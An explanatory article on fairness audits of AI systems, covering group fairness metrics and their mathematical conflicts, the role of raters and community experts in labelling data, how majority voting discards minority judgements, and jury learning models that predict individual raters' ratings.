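# Human-in-the-loop fairness auditing: stakeholder input in data labelling and model evaluation, and the limits to scaling it

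## What a fairness audit checks and where people take part

An AI fairness audit examines whether an AI system treats some people worse than others. The system may make or inform decisions about people, like a model that scores loan applicants, or it may produce text, images or search results. Its developer, a regulator or a hired firm can run the audit, as can an outsider who sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Most published methods are statistical, and a computer does nearly all the work once someone has set them up. The system's stakeholders are the people who use it, are affected by it or are responsible for it. Most have no training in AI and play no part in the calculation, and the argument for involving them is that the calculation leaves out things relevant to fairness.

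### The automated audit, step by step

The auditor first chooses which groups to compare, usually by an attribute that discrimination law protects, such as sex or race. The auditor then chooses a group fairness metric, a number that compares the model's decisions or errors between those groups, and computes it on test data. These data are cases labelled with the correct answer, such as whether a past borrower repaid. The model passes or fails depending on whether the result meets a threshold. Toolkits such as Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn compute the metrics.

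New York City requires a short form of this procedure for automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. For tools that select candidates, the *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* requires the audit to report each category's selection rate, which is the share of applicants who move forward, and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest rate of any category. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) fixes the categories in advance, using the race, ethnicity and sex categories from federal employment reporting.

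A common threshold for the impact ratio is 0.80, which comes from US federal guidelines issued in 1978. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, treats it as a benchmark, not a legal finding. Galdón-Clavell also cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues in which 96% of the audits published in New York reported passing ratios, but only 5% of the employers covered by the law had posted an audit.

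### How the metrics conflict

The impact ratio is one way to measure demographic parity, the condition that a decision does not depend on group. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approved loan, Y = 1 for an applicant who would in fact repay, and G for the applicant's group. Demographic parity then requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).

This needs no labels, so it is easy to compute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to it. A lender could approve qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, and still pass as long as the percentages matched. And if the groups really do repay at different rates, even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would fail. Their own criterion, equalized odds, compares errors:

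P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b) (equal false positive rates)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = b) (equal false negative rates)

A false positive here is a loan made to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a loan refused to someone who would have repaid. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only the second equation.

Calibration concerns what a score means. If the model gives each applicant a score S, calibration requires that people with the same score repay equally often whatever their group:

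P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) for every s.

For yes-or-no decisions, the counterpart is predictive parity, which means that the same share of approved applicants repays in each group. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV).

Suppose a lender receives applications from 100 people in group A, 50 of whom would repay, and 100 people in group B, 20 of whom would repay. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. The lender can choose between two models that treat group A identically.

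| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 | 32 | 50 | 15 |
| Approved and repay | 40 | 16 | 40 | 12 |
| Approved and default | 10 | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.75% |
| PPV | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |

Model 1 passes equalized odds but fails predictive parity, because half of the borrowers it approves in group B default. Model 2 passes predictive parity but fails equalized odds, because it refuses creditworthy applicants in group B at twice the rate of those in group A. Both fail the 0.80 test, with impact ratios of 0.64 and 0.30. Approving 50 people in each group would mean lending to at least 30 people in group B who would default.

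No cleverer model gets round this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the base rate p, the PPV and the two error rates (FPR and FNR) always satisfy

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For Model 2, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.0375 in group B. If the PPV is the same in both groups and p differs, the two error rates cannot both match unless prediction is perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores. Scores can be calibrated and also have equal averages across groups, both among people who have the predicted property and among those who lack it, only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The same limit applies to approximate versions of these conditions and to scores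 assigned by human decision-makers.

Both results came out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, supports both claims. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. The dispute was over which error matters, which cannot be settled mathematically. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the answer depends on the decision being made. Equal false negative rates may suit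 a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates may suit a decision to detain someone, and calibration may suit a clinical score that a physician reads against a single cut-off.

Individual fairness drops groups altogether and requires that similar people receive similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wrote this as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

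where d(x, y) is a distance between two people for the task in question, M(x) gives the probabilities of each outcome for person x, and D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities lie. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. Everything then hangs on d, and Dwork and colleagues count justifying access to such a measure among the hardest parts of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests a lighter arrangement in which a panel of experts scores the similarity of a small sample of pairs. A sample cannot guarantee the full condition for everybody, though it can support a weaker guarantee.

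### What the calculation takes as given

Each number in the loan example depends on something a person supplied beforehand, and in each case different people could supply it.

The table labels applicants by whether they would repay, as if this were known, but a lender finds out only about those who got a loan. In criminal justice, the label for reoffending is often a new arrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant. For many other tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is hateful, the label is the opinion of a rater (a person who labels data or judges a model's outputs), so an audit against those labels measures agreement with the raters.

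An audit's choice of which groups to compare can hide a gap completely. *FairCompass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known case, Buolamwini and Gebru's Gender Shades study of facial analysis software. Error rates differed by up to 20% between men and women and by up to 19% between lighter and darker faces, but accuracy fell as low as 65% for darker-skinned women and was close to 100% for lighter-skinned men. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies and found no statistically detectable difference between men and women overall. But within the middle salary bands, women's impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.786, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. Gender was missing from 24% of the records, so those candidates could not be assigned to any gender group.

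Choosing a metric and a threshold is a value judgement, and researchers have begun to consult the people affected by the decisions about both. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can have identical statistics for group, prediction and outcome even though people would call one fair and the other unfair, so no group metric of the kind defined above can distinguish them. Thresholds are even less well justified. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities of AI systems from 257 papers, and only 26.9% had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Without such a criterion, practitioners rely on their own judgement or on rules of thumb like the 0.80 ratio.

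A fairness metric can only measure the cases included in the test inputs. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but were absent from the agency's pipeline. Galdón-Clavell found this by comparing the data with official labour statistics. Comparing selection rates among the candidates present would have missed it. Test inputs can leave out even more for a chatbot, because its users can type anything, and ordinary users have repeatedly found biases that company tests missed. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents an efficient method for auditing language models, states that its error bounds hold only for the chosen metric, on the chosen distribution of inputs, at one point in time.

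### Harms with a metric and harms without one

The loan example concerns allocative harm, in which a system withholds a resource or an opportunity. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of representational harm that covers showing some social groups less favourably than others, demeaning them, or failing to recognise that they exist. Stereotyping and erasure are typical forms. Rismani and colleagues classed 198 of their 791 measures under allocative harm and 104 under representational harm. Some representational measures count how often each group appears in a system's output, and others test whether a model associates certain words with certain groups.

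These counts are seldom enough for an audit. The group metrics above need either a favourable outcome to distribute or a correct answer to count errors against, and a portrayal often has neither. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) describes an image captioner that often labelled women doctors as nurses, which is an error that can be counted. It also describes an image search for "CEO" that returned mostly pictures of white men. That query has no single right set of pictures. The results could match the actual proportions among chief executives, show equal proportions, or follow some other target. When the search team tried out a fix, many users objected that the company was manipulating the results.

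Meaning also shifts with culture and setting. Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluated language-model systems for representational harm. All 12 had rejected public datasets or tools because these did not fit their systems closely enough. One had examined a dataset for gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many samples contained gendered words but no gender bias. The same person said that even when a tool runs, "you end up with a number" and must still decide when it becomes a problem. The sample was small and came mostly from large technology companies and start-ups, so the interviews identify obstacles but cannot establish how common they are. They also illustrate why a formula cannot easily replace knowledge of who might take offence, and at what.

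### Participatory design, consultation and expert review

The idea of involving such people in technical work is older than machine learning. Participatory design grew out of joint projects between researchers and Scandinavian trade unions in the late 1970s, when workers feared that computers would replace them or make their jobs less skilled. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the projects treated workers as skilled people with a democratic right to shape their tools. Designers were meant to learn how the work was done and to help workers understand what the technology could do. The aim was political as well as practical, and *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) describes it as sharing decisions and redistributing the power to design.

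In a consultation, the organisers ask people for their views and then make the decisions themselves. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) sets out a scale that runs from "consult", where people rank options that others have drawn up, through "include" and "collaborate" to "own", where they decide both the procedure and the outcome. It applies the scale to 80 papers reporting participatory AI projects and places most of them near the low end. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the choice of model or features, the objective or the decision thresholds. None let them rule out using AI, although a search for AI projects was unlikely to find many that did. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) quotes a long-standing criticism of such arrangements by the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein, who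 called participation without a shift in power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

Domain experts, who have professional or lived knowledge of the setting, take part for a different reason, because they can recognise errors that others would miss. A physician can check a medical chatbot's answers without being one of its patients or having any say over its release. The phrase "human in the loop" does not specify who the human is. In FairCompass, which is described as human-in-the-loop, the human is the practitioner, who explores subgroups on a dashboard and follows a decision tree to choose a suitable metric.

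Real projects mix these forms. *Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency* (Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues, 2021) presents a method meant to put users on an equal footing with designers. Twelve members of the public in the United States, Britain and Japan discussed four fictitious loan applications, two of them nearly identical but with opposite outcomes, and said what they would need to know to judge whether the decisions were fair. This is a direct way to find out whom people consider similar. But the researchers turned the answers into screen designs on their own and then brought the designs back for comment, so the participants were closer to consultants than to co-designers on the detailed design.

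### What industry teams asked for

The study by Holstein and colleagues, circulated in 2018 and published in 2019, is an early and still useful account of why companies might want people in the audit. It was the first systematic study of what commercial teams needed to build fairer systems. The team interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed a wider group of 267. Participants came through personal contacts and through teams whose products had already drawn bad press, so they were probably more concerned about fairness than their peers.

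Interviewees wanted larger-scale audits. One recruited eight or ten people at a time for user studies, knowing they could not represent everybody. Another called current testing a "spot check" and wished for a "full bias scan". But many of the same people doubted that audits could be fully automated, because what counts as unfair depended heavily on context. In web search and image captioning, it could depend on the combination of the user's query and the system's output. Published metrics mostly dealt with allocative harm, while complaints to teams working on search, chatbots and captions were often about how people were represented.

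Of the survey respondents who had not found a fairness problem in their products, 80% suspected there was one. About half (51%) said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious issues only after release. A developer on a captioning system that misidentified celebrities from some countries said more data was not a simple fix because nobody on the team knew what a given Taiwanese celebrity looked like, so they could not choose which photographs to add. Holstein and colleagues concluded that researchers should try human-in-the-loop audits, which combine automated methods with human inspection.

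A team building software to grade essays trained it on scores from hired graders, but suspected that irrelevant features of the writing swayed them. One engineer proposed auditing the graders too, by slipping in essays rewritten in another group's style with the content unchanged and checking whether the scores changed.

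## Who labels the data and how their votes are combined

The essay-scoring team's worry about its graders applies to any system whose labels are raters' opinions, because a model trained on those opinions learns to reproduce them. Companies and researchers often buy such labels from online workers. They send each item to several raters, typically three to five, and combine the ratings into a single label, which serves as the correct answer for training and testing the model.

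### What a majority vote discards

Makers of most large datasets combine ratings by majority vote, while some makers of smaller ones ask an expert to settle disagreements. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, point out that both methods assume each item has one correct label, which the majority or the expert is likely to find. This assumption is reasonable when raters make unrelated mistakes about something they can all judge, but it fails when most of them lack the knowledge needed to interpret an item correctly.

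Suppose members of a targeted group use a slur among themselves as a friendly word. One rater in five recognises this use as harmless, and the other four mark it as toxic. If a company draws five raters at random for each comment, the number who recognise the use, X, follows a binomial distribution. They form a majority with probability

P(X ≥ 3) = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

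The final label is therefore "harmless" on about 6% of these comments, although 20% of the individual ratings were. At least one of the five raters recognised the harmless use on 67% of the comments (1 − 0.8⁵), but the majority vote usually discarded that information. Adding raters from the same pool lowers the share of comments labelled "harmless" further, from about 10% with three raters to 6% with five and 2% with nine. Changing the pool does help. If half the raters in it recognised the use, about half of these comments would be labelled "harmless".

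A model trained on these labels will learn to flag the word. An audit will miss the problem if its test labels come from the same process, because it will count every harmless comment the model flags as a correct detection. A metric such as equalized odds then has no errors to compare.

Deployed systems have shown problems of this kind. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research on Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective tended to give higher scores to comments in African American English, and it was more likely to rate drag queens' non-toxic tweets as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. Majority voting need not be the only cause, since the choice of training comments also matters.

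Prabhakaran and colleagues looked for the effect in existing datasets by comparing each rater's labels with the majority label. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. In an emotion dataset, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 for disgust. In a sentiment dataset, Black raters averaged 0.37 and White raters 0.42. That difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. Gender and political affiliation made no significant difference. Majority voting therefore overrode many individual raters, and it overrode Black raters somewhat more than White raters.

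Prabhakaran and colleagues propose publishing disaggregated labels, which keep every rater's label with an identifier for the rater. They also want datasets to include raters' backgrounds where their makers can share them responsibly. Many datasets give only the combined label. Others give the percentage of raters who chose each option, which shows which items are contested but not whether the same people are outvoted every time. Individual labels show this and also let researchers train models that predict each rater's vote, as in jury learning.

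### Rater identity and ratings of text

The largest survey of how people differ on toxicity is *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). The team recruited 17,280 people in the United States and collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Raters differed at least slightly on 85% of the comments. The team had oversampled comments likely to divide people, so ordinary traffic would produce less disagreement.

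The team also asked raters about their backgrounds, beliefs and experience of harassment. It then estimated how each trait changed the odds that a rater would call a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
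| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

An odds ratio of 1.64 means that if one person flags 30% of comments, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ person would flag about 41%. Gender made no significant difference. Kumar and colleagues concluded that no single trait determines how someone reads toxic content. Their figures measure how strict raters are across all kinds of comment, not their specialised knowledge. A rater who knows that a slur is friendly in context would flag fewer comments of that kind, however strict they are in general.

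Goyal and colleagues came closer to testing such knowledge. They gave the same 25,500 news comments to three pools of US raters, one African American, one LGBTQ and one control pool whose members were neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people and a third neither. Each pool gave each comment five ratings. On average the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool.

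Disagreements in opposite directions cancelled out in these averages. On about 12% of comments, the mean toxicity scores of a specialised pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. This is consistent with group members knowing things that outsiders do not. But with only five raters a side, chance would produce some gaps of this size, and comments about identity may also divide raters within each pool.

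More ratings per item reduce that uncertainty. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In its 350-conversation set, 123 US raters each rated every conversation, so differences between groups cannot come from their having seen different material. Each rater answered 16 safety questions, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating. The team found that some demographic traits mattered more than others.

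The gap between the crowd and the company's own specialists was wider. A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five colleagues checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations, even though each conversation had more than a hundred crowd ratings. On 30% of all conversations, the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe. The experts came from the team that writes the rating guidelines, so their labels reflect company policy as well as skill.

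### Images and cultural differences

Newer studies confirm the pattern, and the average differences are again modest. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended the DICES approach to AI-generated images. They recruited 637 raters, in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 prompt-image pairs, most of which had divided earlier safety raters. When raters were asked how harmful they personally found a pair, the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. Both gaps narrowed when raters were asked how harmful other people would find it.

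Combinations of traits were more informative than single ones. Black raters in the youngest age group agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else. The ratio was close to 1 for young raters as a whole.

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated an ordinary labelling job. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from all other raters, then counted the images that, in at least half of the draws, the group flagged and the others passed. Of the 450 bias-related pairs, Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the others passed, or about 6% of a set chosen to be divisive. *Just a strange pic (2025)* also reports higher harm scores from women than from men. One explanation it offers is that women and non-White raters reacted more strongly to image categories that often depicted them.

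Most of this evidence comes from the United States. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that recorded raters' demographics and countries, and found only eight. They grouped the countries into cultural zones using an international survey of values. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped predict ratings even after controlling for demographic traits such as age and gender. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the eight include the image dataset and the larger, US-Indian part of DICES.

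They then divided the countries into four broad groups, by whether their values were more traditional or secular and whether they emphasised survival or self-expression more. In most of the datasets, there were about 10% of items that a majority would probably consider unsafe in exactly one group. For example, all five raters from countries with traditional, self-expressive values found a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. A company that recruited raters only in the secular countries would have labelled it safe. The 10% figure falls to about 3% under a stricter threshold for certainty.

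### The Chicago labelling project

These studies use annotators' identity as a proxy for their knowledge, but a project at Columbia University recruited people directly for what they knew. Social workers and computer scientists there wanted to detect grief and aggression in tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, so that community workers could step in before an online quarrel led to violence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) describe how easily an outsider could misread the posts. An emoji of clapping hands could refer to a shooting, and a tweet that seemed to discuss a killing was quoting a song by a local rapper.

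The project ruled out ordinary crowdsourcing because online workers would lack the local context and the tweets raised serious privacy problems (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018, *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*). The users who posted the tweets were young people of colour in neighbourhoods where police monitor social media, and exposure could lead to surveillance or prosecution. The team asked these users for consent but received no replies. It did not release the tweets, and it reworded the examples it presented so that nobody could search for the originals.

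Frey and colleagues began by hiring two young men who had left gangs. The men did not think of what they knew as expertise, and at first they left out facts that they took to be common knowledge. Working through tweets with people unfamiliar with the setting brought these facts out. Their explanations of 185 tweets then became training material for social work students. For a later set of 1,851 tweets with images, the protocol ran as follows:

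1. The students learned about the neighbourhoods and gang rivalries, spent a week observing 20 Twitter users, and labelled 100 practice tweets, which a trainer checked.
2. Two students and two community experts separately marked each tweet for aggression, loss and substance use.
3. Where the students disagreed, an additional rating broke the tie.
4. Community experts reconciled and validated the final labels.

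*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared the students' and experts' ratings. The two groups largely agreed on loss and substance use but not on aggression. The students marked aggression in 2.9% and 4.8% of tweets, and the experts in 13.4% and 20.3%. The groups conflicted on 19% of tweets, and in about 95% of those cases the experts saw aggression where the students did not.

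Many of these conflicts involved hand gestures. The experts could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the sign, which insults the gang. Neither student treated gestures as a cue for aggression, so comparing their labels revealed no problem, and adding more students probably would not have either. This is an extreme version of the slur example, because none of the student annotators recognised the meaning. One student and both experts were African American, so shared race did not give that student the experts' local knowledge.

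A simple majority vote would have removed much of the experts' input. According to Blandfort and colleagues, at least one rater marked aggression on 457 tweets, but a majority did so on only 185, or 40%. For loss, where the groups mostly agreed, a majority marked it on 308 of 397, or 78%.

Knowledge may not account for the whole gap. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts leaned towards marking aggression because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, while the students may have leaned the other way to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. The students had also learned how to apply the codes, whereas the researchers deliberately gave the experts no definitions. With only two people in each group, individual temperament could also explain part of the difference.

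### How much identity explains

Critics of recruiting raters by demographic group can point to how little demographics predict. The calculation behind this objection starts from a simple model of a rating:

H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij.

H_ij is the rating that person i gives to item j, β₀ is the overall average, u_i is the person's general strictness, v_j is the item's severity and ε_ij is whatever remains. Saakyan and colleagues added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to this model. Adding these traits reduced the unexplained variation in strictness by only about 5% on average across the eight datasets. Adding cultural zone alone reduced it by a similar amount. Saakyan and colleagues also cite research in which individual rating habits or moral values predicted safety labels better than demographics did, although such information is expensive to collect.

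The 5% figure concerns u_i, a person's strictness across the whole dataset, so there can still be large disagreements on particular items. A group that reads a reclaimed slur as harmless and a coded insult as toxic could be no stricter than anyone else overall, just as Goyal's pools differed in both directions but nearly matched on average. The items such a group reads differently matter more for an audit than its average strictness, but those differences would end up in ε_ij.

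The objection applies more strongly to recruitment. A demographic quota brings in people who are somewhat more likely to have the knowledge an audit needs, but the five who rate a given item may still lack it. When the required knowledge is specific, as with Chicago's gang signs, it makes more sense to recruit people who have it. Saakyan and colleagues still recommend balancing raters by demographics and culture, as a practical substitute for measuring each person's values.

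Experts disagree too. The two Chicago experts disagreed about aggression on 13.4% of tweets, compared with 5.7% for the students, though the gap is partly because the students so rarely used the label. Frey and colleagues found that their experts sometimes contradicted each other because their experiences differed, and doubted that every post had one right reading. Experts can also introduce biases. Goyal and colleagues cite a study in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets as sexist nearly twice as often when their language was associated with Black users as when it was associated with White users. Letting an expert decide is therefore easier to justify for a question of fact, such as what a gesture means, than for how offensive a remark is.

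### Separating error from a difference of view

Some disagreement arises because raters misread, lose concentration or click through at random, rather than because they differ in knowledge or opinion. ε_ij also includes these errors. Researchers use several methods to separate them from sincere disagreement, but each has weaknesses.

One way to catch inattentive workers is to plant items with known answers. For *Agreeing to Disagree (2021)*, a study of disagreement about offensive tweets, three linguists labelled a pool of tweets in advance, and each batch of five tweets included one on which all three had agreed. The planted items must be uncontroversial, because otherwise they screen out people whose views differ. For this reason, Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous examples about African Americans and LGBTQ people out of their entry test.

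Raters' behaviour can also suggest that their labels are unreliable. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters, including people who gave every conversation the same label and people who worked suspiciously fast. They calculated how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time. But a strict speed cutoff could have excluded the Chicago experts, who labelled all 1,851 tweets within about 48 hours of receiving them. Patton and colleagues attribute this speed to the experts' ease with the language.

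Screening out inconsistent raters in advance by background seems not to work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences (2026)* studied the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots and found, in two datasets, that demographics, psychological traits and behaviour could not predict how inconsistent a rater would be. Inconsistency depended on the combination of rater and topic.

Patterns across many ratings are more informative, because random mistakes should not depend on a rater's group or an item's content. If raters agree more with their own group than with outsiders, as the young Black raters did in the image study, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In Chicago, Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict whether students and experts would disagree about a tweet from the objects in its picture. After 50 tweets, the model scored about 0.55 on F1, an accuracy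 measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.25 for the statistical baseline. A project could use such a model to send its experts only the tweets on which they are likely to disagree with the students.

Statistics of this kind are of little help in explaining a single unusual vote, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that sincere disagreement remains hard to separate from error. The Chicago team therefore asked the raters about their votes. A researcher went through 40 tweets with each expert, covering about a tenth of the disagreements. One expert had marked a photograph of a handmade card as loss because she recognised it as the kind people send from prison. On some other tweets, the experts said they had selected the wrong code.

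## Models that predict each rater's judgement

The Chicago team could interview its experts about 40 tweets, but nobody can do that for a hundred thousand comments. Two systems from 2022, jury learning and IndieLabel, each train a model on existing disaggregated labels to predict how a particular person would rate an item that person has never seen. The predictions stand in for labels that would take too long or cost too much to collect.

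Kumar and colleagues had already found that tuning a toxicity classifier to each person improved its accuracy by 86% on average. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes that tuning as a single upward or downward adjustment per rater. Such an adjustment captures only a rater's general strictness (u_i in the rating model above), whereas the 2022 systems are also meant to predict how a person reads particular kinds of comment.

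### Jury learning, step by step

Jury learning borrows its design from recommender systems, which predict how much a viewer will like a film from that viewer's ratings of other films. Gordon and colleagues built it on the Kumar dataset, in which most people rated 20 comments each from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). It works as follows:

1. A language model pre-trained on tweets turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar comments have similar lists. A film recommender can use other viewers' ratings of the same film, but a new comment has no ratings, so the system must work from the text.
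2. Each rater also has an embedding, as does each group that raters belong to, such as women or conservatives. Because 20 labels say little about a person, the group embeddings pool information from many people. The personal embedding records how someone differs from their groups.
3. A neural network combines these embeddings and predicts the rating that this person would give this comment.
4. A practitioner, such as a platform's developer, fills the seats of a jury, normally 12. A seat can specify one trait or several (a Black LGBTQ+ woman, for instance), or a particular rater.
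5. The system randomly draws raters who fit the seats, predicts each one's rating and averages the 12 predictions. If the labels are yes or no, it takes a majority vote instead.
6. It repeats the draw many times (100 in the evaluation) and returns the median result.

For comment j, the verdict is therefore

V_j = median over t = 1, …, 100 of (1/12) Σ_{i ∈ J_t} r̂_ij,

where J_t is the t-th jury drawn and r̂_ij is the predicted rating of juror i. In the toxicity tests, a verdict of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counted as toxic. This median-of-means estimate changes little if the model is wrong about a few jurors, but it offers no protection against an error that affects most of them. The system also shows how the juries split, for example 85% for "toxic" and 15% against.

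The jury's makeup can depend on the comment. A platform might keep the makeup of six seats the same for every comment and give the other six to women when a comment concerns harassment of women, or to Black jurors when it concerns racism.

A practitioner can also ask how different the jury would have to be to reach the opposite verdict. The system looks for this counterfactual jury by minimising

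Σ_k (p_k − p*_k)²,

where p_k is the number of seats that group k has now and p*_k the number it would have. The new jury must still have 12 members and must reverse the verdict. Suppose members of group A would rate a comment 0.6 on average and members of group B would rate it 1.7. A jury of nine As and three Bs averages 0.875, so the comment passes. Moving one seat to group B raises the average to 0.97, and moving a second raises it to 1.06, which makes the comment toxic. The verdict depended on two seats.

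### How accurate the predictions were

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments held out from training. They measured mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted rating and the rater's own. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody, had an MAE of 0.90. A version of jury learning that used only raters' groups had an MAE of 0.81, and the full version had 0.61. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from modelling individuals within their groups.

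The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups of raters than for others. Its MAE was 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters, whereas jury learning's was 0.62 and 0.65. The team also had 550 comments with ratings from ten people each, and treated each set of ten as a jury. Jury learning predicted these juries' average ratings with an MAE of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

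Later work on the same dataset helps separate the sources of the improvement. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, gave a model different kinds of information about each rater. The survey answers in the table include which forums raters use and whether they have seen toxic content.

| Information given to the model | MAE |
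|---|---|
| Comment text only | 0.75 |
| Text and demographics | 0.71 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.70 |
| Text and the rater's past ratings | 0.66 |
| All of these | 0.61 |

The best result equals jury learning's, but a model given no information about the rater already reached 0.75, about halfway from Gordon's standard classifier to jury learning. The comparison is rough because the two teams' test sets may differ, but it suggests that part of the apparent benefit of modelling people comes from better handling of the text. Past ratings helped more than demographics. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found the same for fine-tuned language models across several datasets. Adding age, gender, race and education brought no significant improvement, while adding a person's own labels brought a fairly large one.

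The method of combining the information also mattered. Jaggi and colleagues tried a form of neural collaborative filtering similar to jury learning, and it barely improved on their baseline, with an MAE of about 0.80 compared with 0.81.

### The moderators' juries

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of Discord and Reddit communities, and paid them $40 each, to find out what juries people would choose. Each moderator saw a set of sample comments and filled 12 jury seats for an imaginary platform, choosing jurors by gender, race and political affiliation. The team excluded two moderators from the jury analysis because they had used "Other" to mean "any".

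The dataset's "implicit jury", the average make-up of the people whose ratings decide each comment's label, was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times its share of non-White jurors, or about nine seats in 12. They had 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors, which is possible only because that share was at most about 3%.

Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they had aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten had favoured groups that the sample comments targeted. The form probably influenced them too. Only one of its seven racial categories was White, so anyone who spread the seats evenly would have produced a mostly non-White jury.

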